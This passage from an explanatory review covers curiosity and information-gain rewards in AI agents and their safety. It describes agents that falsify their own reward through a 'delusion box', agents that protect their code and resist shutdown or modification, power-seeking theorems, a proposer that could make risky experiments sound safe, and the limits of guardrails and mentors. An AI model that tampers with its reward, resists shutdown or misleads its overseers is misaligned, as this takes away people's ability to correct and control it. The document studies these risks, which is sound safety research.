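Here, "trap" means only an accident that ends the agent's own learning, such as the destruction of its only sensor. An accident that kills a bystander is a trap only to the extent that the bystander was a source of information. The agent also can't avoid a trap unless it has reason to suspect one. Other theorists have proved that sufficiently thorough explorers end up destroyed or incapacitated in worlds where some mistakes are irreversible.

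*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a small example in which the exact scoring rule changes which of two actions an agent picks. The first action reveals which of two hypotheses is true, but the world has only a 10% chance of continuing afterward. The second reveals nothing, and the world has a 50% chance of continuing. One version of the entropy reward scores the first action at 0.432 and the second at 0.5, so the agent picks the uninformative action. Leike and Hutter correct this by rescaling the probabilities to cover only continuing worlds. The first action then scores 1 bit and the second 0, so in this one-step example the corrected agent accepts a 90% chance that the world will end.

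No computer can run these agents exactly, though Leike and Hutter prove that a program could approach their behaviour in the limit. Aslanides and colleagues stress that such algorithms are models of rational behaviour and aren't meant to be efficient. The results therefore describe how an information reward would lead an agent to behave if it had no practical constraints.

### Delusion and survival

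A reward-maximising agent may find it easier to falsify its reward than to earn it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studied this problem by giving four idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. One agent sought reward, one pursued a fixed goal, one tried to predict its observations, and one sought knowledge.

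The reward-seeker programs the box to show the maximum reward forever. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. The goal-seeker makes the box display whatever counts as success, and the predictor makes it display something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box. It wrote the box's program, so it learns nothing new from the output, and using the box keeps it from observing the world outside.

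Orseau told MIRI that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake in this way. This advantage over an outcome reward depends on where the reward is computed. In Ring and Orseau's model, the box alters observations, but the agent computes its own information gain correctly. If a separate computer calculates the information reward for a trained agent, the agent might still gain by tampering with that computer. Even without tampering, an agent can earn the reward for a false conclusion, as in the timer example.

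Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agents' code. The reward-seeker already has access to unlimited false reward, so it now behaves as if its only goal were to survive. Such an agent may stop exploring. In one of their examples, the world deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After learning this, the agent never tries the action again, so it never finds out whether the action later becomes harmless.

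The knowledge-seeking agent must prevent the world from modifying it, because a modified agent may no longer choose informative actions. Its score depends on how much it knows at some distant date, so it has reason to protect its code, sensors and power supply until then. It doesn't become a pure survival agent, since it learns nothing by merely staying intact, but Ring and Orseau describe it as "somewhat more timorous" under the threat of death. They nevertheless conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to implement artificial general intelligence. They argue for their results but formally prove only some of them.

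### Do the power-seeking theorems apply?

Better-known theoretical work reaches similar conclusions about survival for agents with many different goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues consider a world with a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. They define a state's power as the reward an optimal agent could expect to collect from there onwards, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. They prove that states with more options have at least as much power for most reward functions, and that optimal agents tend to keep their options open.

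"Most" means most of the ways to assign the same rewards to the states. Suppose one door leads to permanent shutdown and another leads to a room with two places where the agent can stay. These three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and in four of them the highest reward is behind the second door. With more places in the room, that share would be larger.

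The theorems assume that a state gives the same reward on every visit, but an information reward depends on what the agent has already observed. The first reading at a dial setting may earn half a bit and the hundredth almost nothing. A standard solution, described in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), is to include the agent's beliefs in the state. "Dial at three, β unknown" and "dial at three, β known" are then different states with different rewards.

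Although this makes the information reward look like an ordinary one, the counting argument still doesn't apply to it. Beliefs about β can take infinitely many values, and the theorems above cover only finite sets of states. Even in a finite version, shuffling the rewards would produce goals unrelated to learning, such as a reward for becoming less certain. Most of these shuffled goals favour keeping options open, but that is little evidence about the single goal the designer chose. Results about long-run average reward don't help either. In the heater example, if x has an upper limit, total information grows only logarithmically with the number of trials, so the average per trial tends to zero whatever the agent does.

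Another approach is to count whole histories. An agent that makes ten binary choices, each of which affects what it sees, can produce 1,024 different observation histories, while an agent that is switched off can produce only one. If the goal depends only on observations, staying on is optimal for nearly all ways of shuffling the scores among histories. But if the goal also depends on the sequence of actions, an agent whose actions no longer have an effect can still produce 1,024 different sequences, and the advantage of staying on disappears. An information reward depends on both actions and observations, so this count doesn't show whether it favours staying on.

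A direct argument works better because it applies to the actual reward and needs no claim about most others. The expected information gain from an experiment is never negative, and an agent that is switched off gains nothing. An agent that maximises information therefore does at least as well by staying on, and strictly better if it can still answer any open question. The incentive to stay on is no stronger than the information the agent has left to gain. An agent that has narrowed eight equally likely hypotheses to two has at most 1 bit left, so a penalty of more than 1 bit for resisting shutdown would be enough to stop it from resisting.

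Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises broader objections to Turner's theorems. He points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. The theorems then imply that most goals favour entering Dreamland and staying there. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. An information reward supports the second conclusion, because counting sheep teaches an agent no more than shutdown does, however many states Dreamland contains.

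Thorstad also distinguishes between finding power useful and pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This defence could apply to an agent that has other values besides its information reward, but not to a pure knowledge-seeking agent, which has no other values to restrain it. Even so, the direct argument implies only that such an agent would prefer to keep running and retain its access to experiments. How much it would take from others depends on what it still wants to know and how hard that is to find out.

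Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes the assumption that agents are optimal. It extends the results to any decision-maker that chooses based on the expected utility of outcomes and can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its parameters. The conclusion is still about most parameter settings, so Thorstad's objection about individual agents remains.

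### Empowerment

Some designers reward control directly through empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes. Caron and colleagues define it as the mutual information between an action and the next state, given the current state. A dial that reliably makes the room either warm or cool gives an agent up to 1 bit of empowerment. If the room reaches the chosen setting only 90% of the time, the maximum falls to 0.53 bits.

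Empowerment is closely related to an information reward, as the heater example shows. Suppose the agent already knows β and draws x from a bell curve centred on zero with variance P. The mutual information between x and Y is then ½ log₂(1 + β²P/σ²), which is the earlier formula for one trial with the roles of β and x exchanged. Both quantities increase when interventions get larger or the noise gets smaller. But the agent has less left to learn about β as it runs more trials, whereas its empowerment lasts as long as the dial works, so rewarding empowerment gives it a permanent reason to keep control.

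*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers penalising empowerment, rather than rewarding it, to prevent side effects. It objects that empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, not how large its impact is. A button that can cut off the electricity to a million homes provides at most 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. By contrast, if somebody writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is high even though the notes may change nothing else. A penalty could also backfire, for example by leading an agent to break a vase so that it can't break it later.

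The same objection limits what anyone can conclude from the similarity of the formulas. An agent that seeks information or empowerment may want fine control over a small, quiet place, such as a sealed test chamber. Whether it also has a large impact depends on the questions it is trying to answer and the obstacles it faces.

### The case for a curious machine

Curiosity is arguably among the safer things to reward. Caron and colleagues prove that rewards based on information gain shrink to zero as an agent becomes certain about how its surroundings work. An agent choosing among eight equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at most 3 bits in total, whatever it does. When designers add an information reward to a task reward, the information term gradually disappears, leaving the original task.

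This reassurance is strongest for narrow questions. In the heater example, total information has no upper limit because the agent can always estimate β to one more decimal place, and a larger intervention is the quickest way to do so. A penalty for harm solves that problem within the model. At c = 0.125, the agent stops once the sum of x² over all its trials reaches 3. But an agent with a goal as broad as understanding the universe would have new questions for as long as it ran.

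Elon Musk proposed such a goal in July 2023, when he introduced his company xAI. He argued that a "maximally curious" AI would favour the survival of humanity, because a world with people in it is much more interesting than one without them. Orseau and colleagues' result on traps gives this idea some formal support. An agent that values future information has a reason not to destroy a rich source of it, particularly one it could never rebuild.

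The writer Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. He observed that scientists are often curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. He argued that an AI might find flourishing people interesting for a while and then move on to something else. He also doubted that developers could reliably give an AI this goal.

The mathematics mostly supports Alexander. An agent earns nothing for observing what it can already predict, so the decline in reward that reassures designers of narrow experiments also applies to studying people. While people remain unpredictable, the agent learns faster by intervening on them than by watching, and faster still by controlling their surroundings. Under Musk's argument, the agent has a reason to keep some people alive, but not to keep all of them alive or to leave them free or unharmed. Designers need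 to add something to the information reward to protect people from experiments.

### Closing the gaps in a price

Penalising harm is one such addition, but the penalty covers only the harms the designer has listed. Suppose the penalty is set at the correct rate of 0.125 and applied to x² alone, and the agent can cut the noise from σ = 1 to σ = 0.1 by locking everyone out of the building. The best x² rises only from 3 to 3.99, so the dial causes little extra harm. But the information rises from 1 bit to 4.3 bits, and the lockout carries no penalty. A designer who discovers this can add a penalty for locking doors, and must then find whatever the agent would do instead.

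An impact penalty is meant to avoid the need for such lists by penalising change in general. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner discussed a version called attainable utility preservation, which he developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which needn't include anything people care about. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve those goals afterwards, compared with doing nothing. It is penalised for a difference in either direction, which gives it a reason to avoid both breaking things and gaining power. Locking people out of a building would probably change the agent's ability to achieve many goals, so it would be penalised even if nobody had thought to list that action.

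However, learning also increases an agent's ability to achieve goals. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to warm the room, and the agent doesn't know which way to turn the dial. Without a trial it would choose correctly half the time. After one trial at x = 1 it would be right 75% of the time, and after one at x = 10, 97%. If the penalty includes this improvement, it penalises the same learning that the information reward encourages. If the penalty is based only on the physical state, it lets the agent learn but misses the power that comes from knowledge. The choice between these penalties matters much more for research on dangerous subjects than for a heater.

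Impact penalties also need a suitable baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing works when inaction is safe, but if an experiment is already under way with a heater running, doing nothing may be the most damaging choice.

### Separating the proposer from the experimenter

A third remedy is to have one system propose experiments and someone else carry them out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) includes this separation in a larger proposal called Scientist AI. The proposed system would have no goals in the world. Its world model would generate theories to explain data, and its inference machine would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, so scientific discovery doesn't require a reinforcement learning agent.

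In the heater example, such a system could report that one trial at x = 10 would yield 3.33 bits and one at x = 1 would yield 0.5 bits. It would gain nothing from either trial, so it would have no incentive to control its surroundings, for example by locking the doors or resisting being switched off. It would still rank the largest intervention first by information, and whoever reads the list would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

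Developers could also easily undo the separation by accident. If they trained the proposing system on the information its experiments produced, it would score higher when people carried out its most informative suggestions, so it could gain by making a risky experiment sound safe. Bengio and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem and propose a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. They also suggest restricting some questions to hypothetical situations, so that the system's answers are less likely to influence the events they describe. Their paper argues for a research plan without equations, so its safety claims aren't proven in the way the theorems about knowledge-seeking agents are.

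They also propose using the system as a guardrail for agents that do act. Before each experiment, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. This would cover harms that a penalty on x leaves out, provided that the world model can predict them. But an information-seeking agent looks for experiments whose results are hard to predict. When the uncertain result is itself the damage, as with the blown fuse, the guardrail has the least evidence for estimating the risk of the experiments the agent favours most.

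## What theory says about mistakes that cannot be undone

Most theoretical guarantees for learning algorithms don't cover mistakes that cannot be undone. A blown fuse can be replaced, but if overloaded wiring burns down a building, nothing the agent learns afterwards will restore it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, assuming that the learner can make up for any error later.

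A problem called Heaven or Hell illustrates the difficulty. An agent has two switches. One brings a reward of 1 at every later step, the other brings a reward of 0 forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes a similar argument by swapping what the two actions do. This creates a second world that looks the same until the agent acts, so an agent following any rule that avoids the trap in one world falls into it in the other. Tossing a coin loses half the available reward, on average, in both worlds.

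A useful guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Many researchers assume that the environment is ergodic or that somebody resets it after each attempt. Others lower the standard and judge the agent only on what it can still achieve from its current state.

### Optimal from here on

Asymptotic optimality is the best-known of these lower standards. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that even this standard is too demanding for an agent in a dangerous world.

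Let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far, and let ν be the world. The value V is the reward the agent can expect from now on, with distant rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V* is the value of the best policy for that world. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

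where h with the subscript <t is the history before step t. A computable world is one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired precision. This takes in some very odd worlds, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow.

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over the agent's lifetime goes to zero. Suppose one button pays out two thirds of the time and another one third. A strongly optimal agent's chance of pressing the worse button must go to zero, but a weakly optimal agent may keep returning to it in bursts, as long as the share of its time spent in those bursts goes to zero.

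Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy *given the same history*. After the building has burned down, even the best policy earns nothing, so the agent counts as optimal.

### Why such an agent has to try everything

The proof assumes that no course of action in the true world has a value that approaches 1. This assumption, called No Heaven, still allows the maximum reward to occur often. For example, if each step counts for 10% less than the one before, a reward of 1 on every other step gives a value that alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47.

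Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove the Try Everything lemma. For any computable plan, any number of steps and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out the plan for that many steps from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the plan is to turn the heater dial to nine when the room is cold. The agent has done this 20 times, blowing a fuse each time, and never does it again, although the room keeps getting cold. Now imagine a second world that matches the real one until the 21st attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. This world is also computable, so the agent has to do well there too. But the agent never makes the 21st attempt, so its observations and rewards are the same in both worlds. In the second world, the best policy has a value of 1 every time the room is cold,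 because one turn of the dial would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent's value stays below 1 by some fixed margin, because No Heaven holds for the rewards it is getting. The gap never closes, which contradicts the claim that the agent is asymptotically optimal.

Twenty million blown fuses wouldn't change this, since there is also a computable world in which attempt 20,000,001 brings reward forever. The argument extends to longer plans by induction. If the agent carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from an imagined large reward, so by the same argument it must also take the tenth step.

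### Every event happens or goes out of reach

An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which some plan would cause the event, within a fixed number of steps, with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. After N separate attempts, the chance that the event still hasn't happened is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because an event that never happens may remain accessible on increasingly rare occasions.

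The paper's title comes from the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. An agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because they reason that an advanced agent in the real world has so many ways to destroy itself that losing them all would mean losing much of its ability. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program. It also doesn't suit a heater with a thermal cut-out, even though the cut-out makes overheating inaccessible.

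The theorem also covers injuries to other people, but only those that leave a trace in the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards, because the paper defines events by that record.

### Exploring for information does not avoid the result

The theorem can apply even to an agent that explores intelligently. BayesExp and Inq, two agents proved to be asymptotically optimal, pursue an ordinary task reward but use expected information gain to decide when and how to explore. BayesExp, which is weakly asymptotically optimal, explores in bursts whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

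In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced an agent called Inq and proved it strongly optimal, provided that it doesn't become more and more farsighted. At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to yield as much information as possible. Its chance of taking an expedition's next step is proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)) for an expedition of m steps. The cap keeps the chances from adding up to more than 1. Because Inq starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so its chance of exploring goes to zero.

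This resembles the fading information rewards that Caron and colleagues studied, but the chance of exploring can go to zero without exploration ever ending. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about seven times, on average, in the first thousand steps and 14 times in the first million, and it never stops for good. BayesExp and Inq both try everything in the sense of the lemma, even if No Heaven fails.

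Inq explores much like a knowledge-seeking agent but has less reason to avoid traps. It scores an expedition only on the information gained before the expedition ends, so a fatal last step does not lower the score.

### A Bayesian agent that stops

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser that may stop exploring, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example of how such an agent stops exploring. One action always yields a reward of 0.5. The other either yields 0 forever or yields 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to "forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, which is one quarter for step 0 and one twelfth for step 1. It values reward at each step 0.9 times as much as reward at the step before.

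If the agent never tests the second action, its value is 0.5. If it tests once at step 0, it has a one in four chance of earning 1 forever. Otherwise it loses the first step's reward and goes back to the safe action, which gives 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The value of testing is therefore

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.45=0.5875$$

which is better than 0.5, so the agent should explore early on.

Suppose the agent tests at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another test is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent does better to take its 0.5 and never test again. If the second action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could have from then on.

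This example involves no danger. The agent stops only because each test reduces its reward by half a unit and success has become unlikely, and a risk of destruction would give it a reason to stop sooner. Cohen and colleagues call stopping reasonable given their theorem. In a discussion of the online post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why the answer isn't simply to build such agents. Cohen replied that how much they explore depends entirely on their prior beliefs, and that almost any policy is optimal under some prior. A Bayesian agent with the wrong prior could still test the dial at nine until the house burns down.

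### How much the theorem covers

The theorem concerns infinite time and gives no rate of accidents. Suppose an agent tries a dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t, and each try has a one in a thousand chance of destroying it. Its chance of being destroyed in the first million steps is about 1.4%, and the expected number of tries would reach a thousand only after roughly 10^434 steps. Another agent covered by the same theorem might try the action a thousand times in its first hour.

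The proof also depends on the agent taking every computable world seriously, including the ones with a jackpot after the 21st blown fuse. People don't do this. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. The proof no longer applies if a designer lets the agent dismiss such possibilities, and a reader suggested in the online discussion that knowing the laws of physics would let it do so. Cohen answered that one is only "pretty sure" of those laws, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. So the dilemma remains without the proof, but it then rests on an argument about particular risks rather than a theorem.

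The theorem applies only to agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, not to every agent that receives an information reward. A neural network of fixed size can't represent all of those worlds. A trained agent with an information bonus may explore much less than the lemma requires, but it may also be more reckless than Inq in its first week. The theorem does rule out guaranteeing both that an agent will eventually do as well as possible in any world and that it will stay safe while a fatal action remains within its reach.

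### Letting someone else explore

In the online post, Cohen advises, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would have a person or some other trusted party explore instead. The paper compares this to how parents try to arrange a world where their child may break an arm but not a neck.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for this purpose. It starts with beliefs about the world and about how its mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by handing control to the mentor for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward.

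Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that its value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. The proof holds for any computable world, provided that Mentee's hypotheses include the mentor's true policy. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but must be trusted to avoid whatever disaster the designer fears.

Cohen and colleagues say that letting the mentor veto dangerous actions instead is better if the mentor can recognise the danger, since a veto interferes less. But they worry that some dangerous sequences of actions are so complex and unfamiliar that a mentor would never carry them out but also wouldn't recognise them as dangerous. The guardrail proposed by Bengio and colleagues has the same weakness.

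Only Mentee's exploration is safe, so it may still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. The guarantee also compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current position, so Mentee would meet the guarantee even in a trap that the mentor couldn't escape.

In a small simulation, Mentee had to find reward dispensers on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq and a third explorer, which all kept exploring until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, which wandered at random but avoided the traps, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. However, the mentor knew where every trap was, and in research on a new chemical reaction there may be nobody with comparable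 knowledge.

### An advisor who is safe but not skilled

Kosoy proved a stronger guarantee for a narrower set of worlds, with a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. It compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so falling into a trap counts as a failure. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have more than some minimum chance of taking the best action. Where every action is safe, an advisor who acts at random is enough. For the heater, the advisor could be someone who never turns the dial to nine but otherwise turns it at random.

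Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the world and the advisor's habits. The agent regularly picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the plan that would be best if it were true. Before each action, the agent checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent lets the advisor act and learns by watching. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls too low, so there is a small chance that it drops the true one.

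If the agent cares about roughly H steps into the future, its total loss grows as H^(3/4) and the number of times it delegates grows as H^(1/4). For H of 10,000, these terms are 1,000 and 10. But both bounds also include a factor that grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. With a hundred hypotheses, this factor multiplies each figure by more than a thousand, so the bounds are not useful until H is far larger.

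### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Real agents rarely see exactly the same situation twice, so assuming a finite list of states is a serious restriction. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not make this assumption. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to keep its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of these probabilities, close to the mentor's. It never sees the probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

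To learn about situations it hasn't asked about, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if the mentor approved an action in one situation, the extra risk of taking it in another is at most some constant L times the distance between the two situations. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably call for the same treatment. The assumption fails if the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, unless the agent's measure of distance accounts for the jump.

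This assumption alone isn't enough to guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose rate of asking its mentor for help falls to zero will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose situations lie on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and which of two actions is safe varies from section to section without any pattern. With L equal to 1, a wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.0025%. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. If half of those guesses are wrong, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

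The problem becomes solvable if we assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting where no mistake is fatal. The agent then runs a standard learning algorithm and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every situation in which it has seen the mentor take that action. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and this distance rule limits the harm each one can do. As the planned number of steps grows, both the added chance of catastrophe and the rate of asking go to zero.

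The 2024 paper covered only survival and left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible changes and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that it can. They split the agent's shortfall into two parts. One is the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have, and the other is the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's current situation. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe reliably enough keeps both losses small.

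The drawback is the number of questions. Over T steps it grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would need:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Questions in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

With ten numbers, the rate of asking would fall to 1% only after about 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent only comes close to the mentor's performance, so a mentor who will eventually cause a disaster gives little protection. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

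The proofs also require the agent to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, and present methods are far from doing so. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports a test on CoinRun, a video game in which agents had learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents ran past it. Two established types of unfamiliarity detector did no better than handing over to an expert at random. One of the best methods just asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun.

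### When there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the helper with a safe default. At each step the agent either commits to a policy it learned in training or abstains, which always earns 0. Committing can lose any amount, but it earns something positive in the most familiar situation, and the reward can't fall too steeply as situations become less familiar. For example, if the reward starts at 1 and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance from the most familiar situation, committing can't lose anything within half a unit or more than 1 within a whole unit.

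As Plaut describes it, the agent commits within a region around the familiar situation unless it already has enough evidence of a loss there. Outside that region, it always abstains. The region is larger when the agent expects to run longer. The agent's average loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, goes to zero without any help.

The result assumes that situations arise independently of one another and of what the agent has done. A mistake may therefore do enormous harm, but it can't make later situations worse, as a fire would. The agent also needs a safe default action and, as with impact penalties, doing nothing may not be safe.

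## How agents behave when paid for curiosity, impact or results

The agents in the theorems maximise their rewards exactly. Trained agents use approximations of these rewards and learn from limited experience, so they may not behave as the theorems predict. Experiments are needed to find out whether they seek control, make large changes or run into danger.

### Playing games without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and two mazes. The agents received no reward for the score. A neural network f predicted what would follow each action, and the agent's reward was the squared error of that prediction:

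$$r_t=\lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

Here x is what the agent sees, a is its action, and φ turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers so the network doesn't have to predict every pixel. This is a reward for prediction error, not an information reward.

The curious agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the choice of φ. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with a larger training run discovered 11 levels. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers place new sights where they want players to go, so seeking new sights often raises the score. Laboratories are not laid out to guide experimenters this way.

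In two-player Pong, both paddles were controlled by agents rewarded for curiosity and not for winning. Their rallies grew so long that they reached a limit of the emulator, which began to cycle through background colours and stopped responding.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, although they received no signal that death was bad. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying only returned the agents to the beginning. They had seen the beginning many times and could predict it well, so returning there gave them little reward.

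Suppose a curiosity-driven agent earns 1 unit of reward per step in ordinary play and 0.1 per step in the opening, and needs 50 steps after dying to get back to unfamiliar ground. Dying then loses it 45 units. If the death itself triggered a new scene worth more than 45 units, the agent would do better to die. It avoids dying only because the restart is familiar, and a serious accident in a laboratory would probably be unlike anything it had seen.

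Random events caused no visible trouble in the games, so Burda and colleagues tested their effect in a nine-room maze with a goal in the farthest room. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the experimenters added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The theory of entropy rewards predicts this attraction to noise that an agent can create.

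The same thing happened by accident in one of the 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A developer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red with a reward for every new screen. The agent left the first building but stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new. An agent stuck in this way wastes computing time but disturbs very little.

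### Paying for change

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, rewarded agents directly for changing their surroundings. Their reward for an action that leads from state s_t to state s_{t+1} is

$$r_t=\frac{\lVert\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\rVert}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two states, as described by φ. N is the number of times the agent has visited the new state during the current episode. For the same change, a fourth visit earns half as much as the first. Without N, the agent could keep earning rewards by moving back and forth between two very different states.

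The description φ is trained through two prediction tasks. One network predicts which action led from one state to the next, and another predicts the next description from the current one and the action. Features that the agent can't influence don't help predict the action, so training does little to make φ include them. Raileanu and Rocktäschel kept the agent's reward out of the training of φ. Otherwise, the agent could have increased its reward by moving the descriptions further apart without changing anything in the maze.

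They measured the average reward for each type of action in a maze of connected rooms:

| Reward | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| Prediction error | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |
| Novelty (error in predicting a random network) | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |

The rewards have different scales, so the useful comparisons are within rows. RIDE gave about 2.7 times as much reward for opening a door as for moving forward, while prediction error gave almost the same reward for both. With no other reward, RIDE agents explored all ten rooms of newly generated mazes, but agents with the three rival rewards got no further than the fourth room.

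RIDE's reward also remained substantial after 100 million frames of training, when the other rewards had almost vanished. An information reward fades as the agent learns, but RIDE still rewards the agent for opening a door in a new episode, even if the agent can already predict the result exactly.

RIDE is the reverse of an impact penalty. The experiment shows that agents learn to seek change when designers reward it, but not that an information reward would have the same effect. The mazes contained doors, keys, balls and boxes, but nothing of value that an agent could destroy. If smashing a door altered φ as much as opening it, the formula would give both the same reward. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest that future algorithms should distinguish desirable from undesirable impact, partly so that agents act safely.

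### Lava and ice

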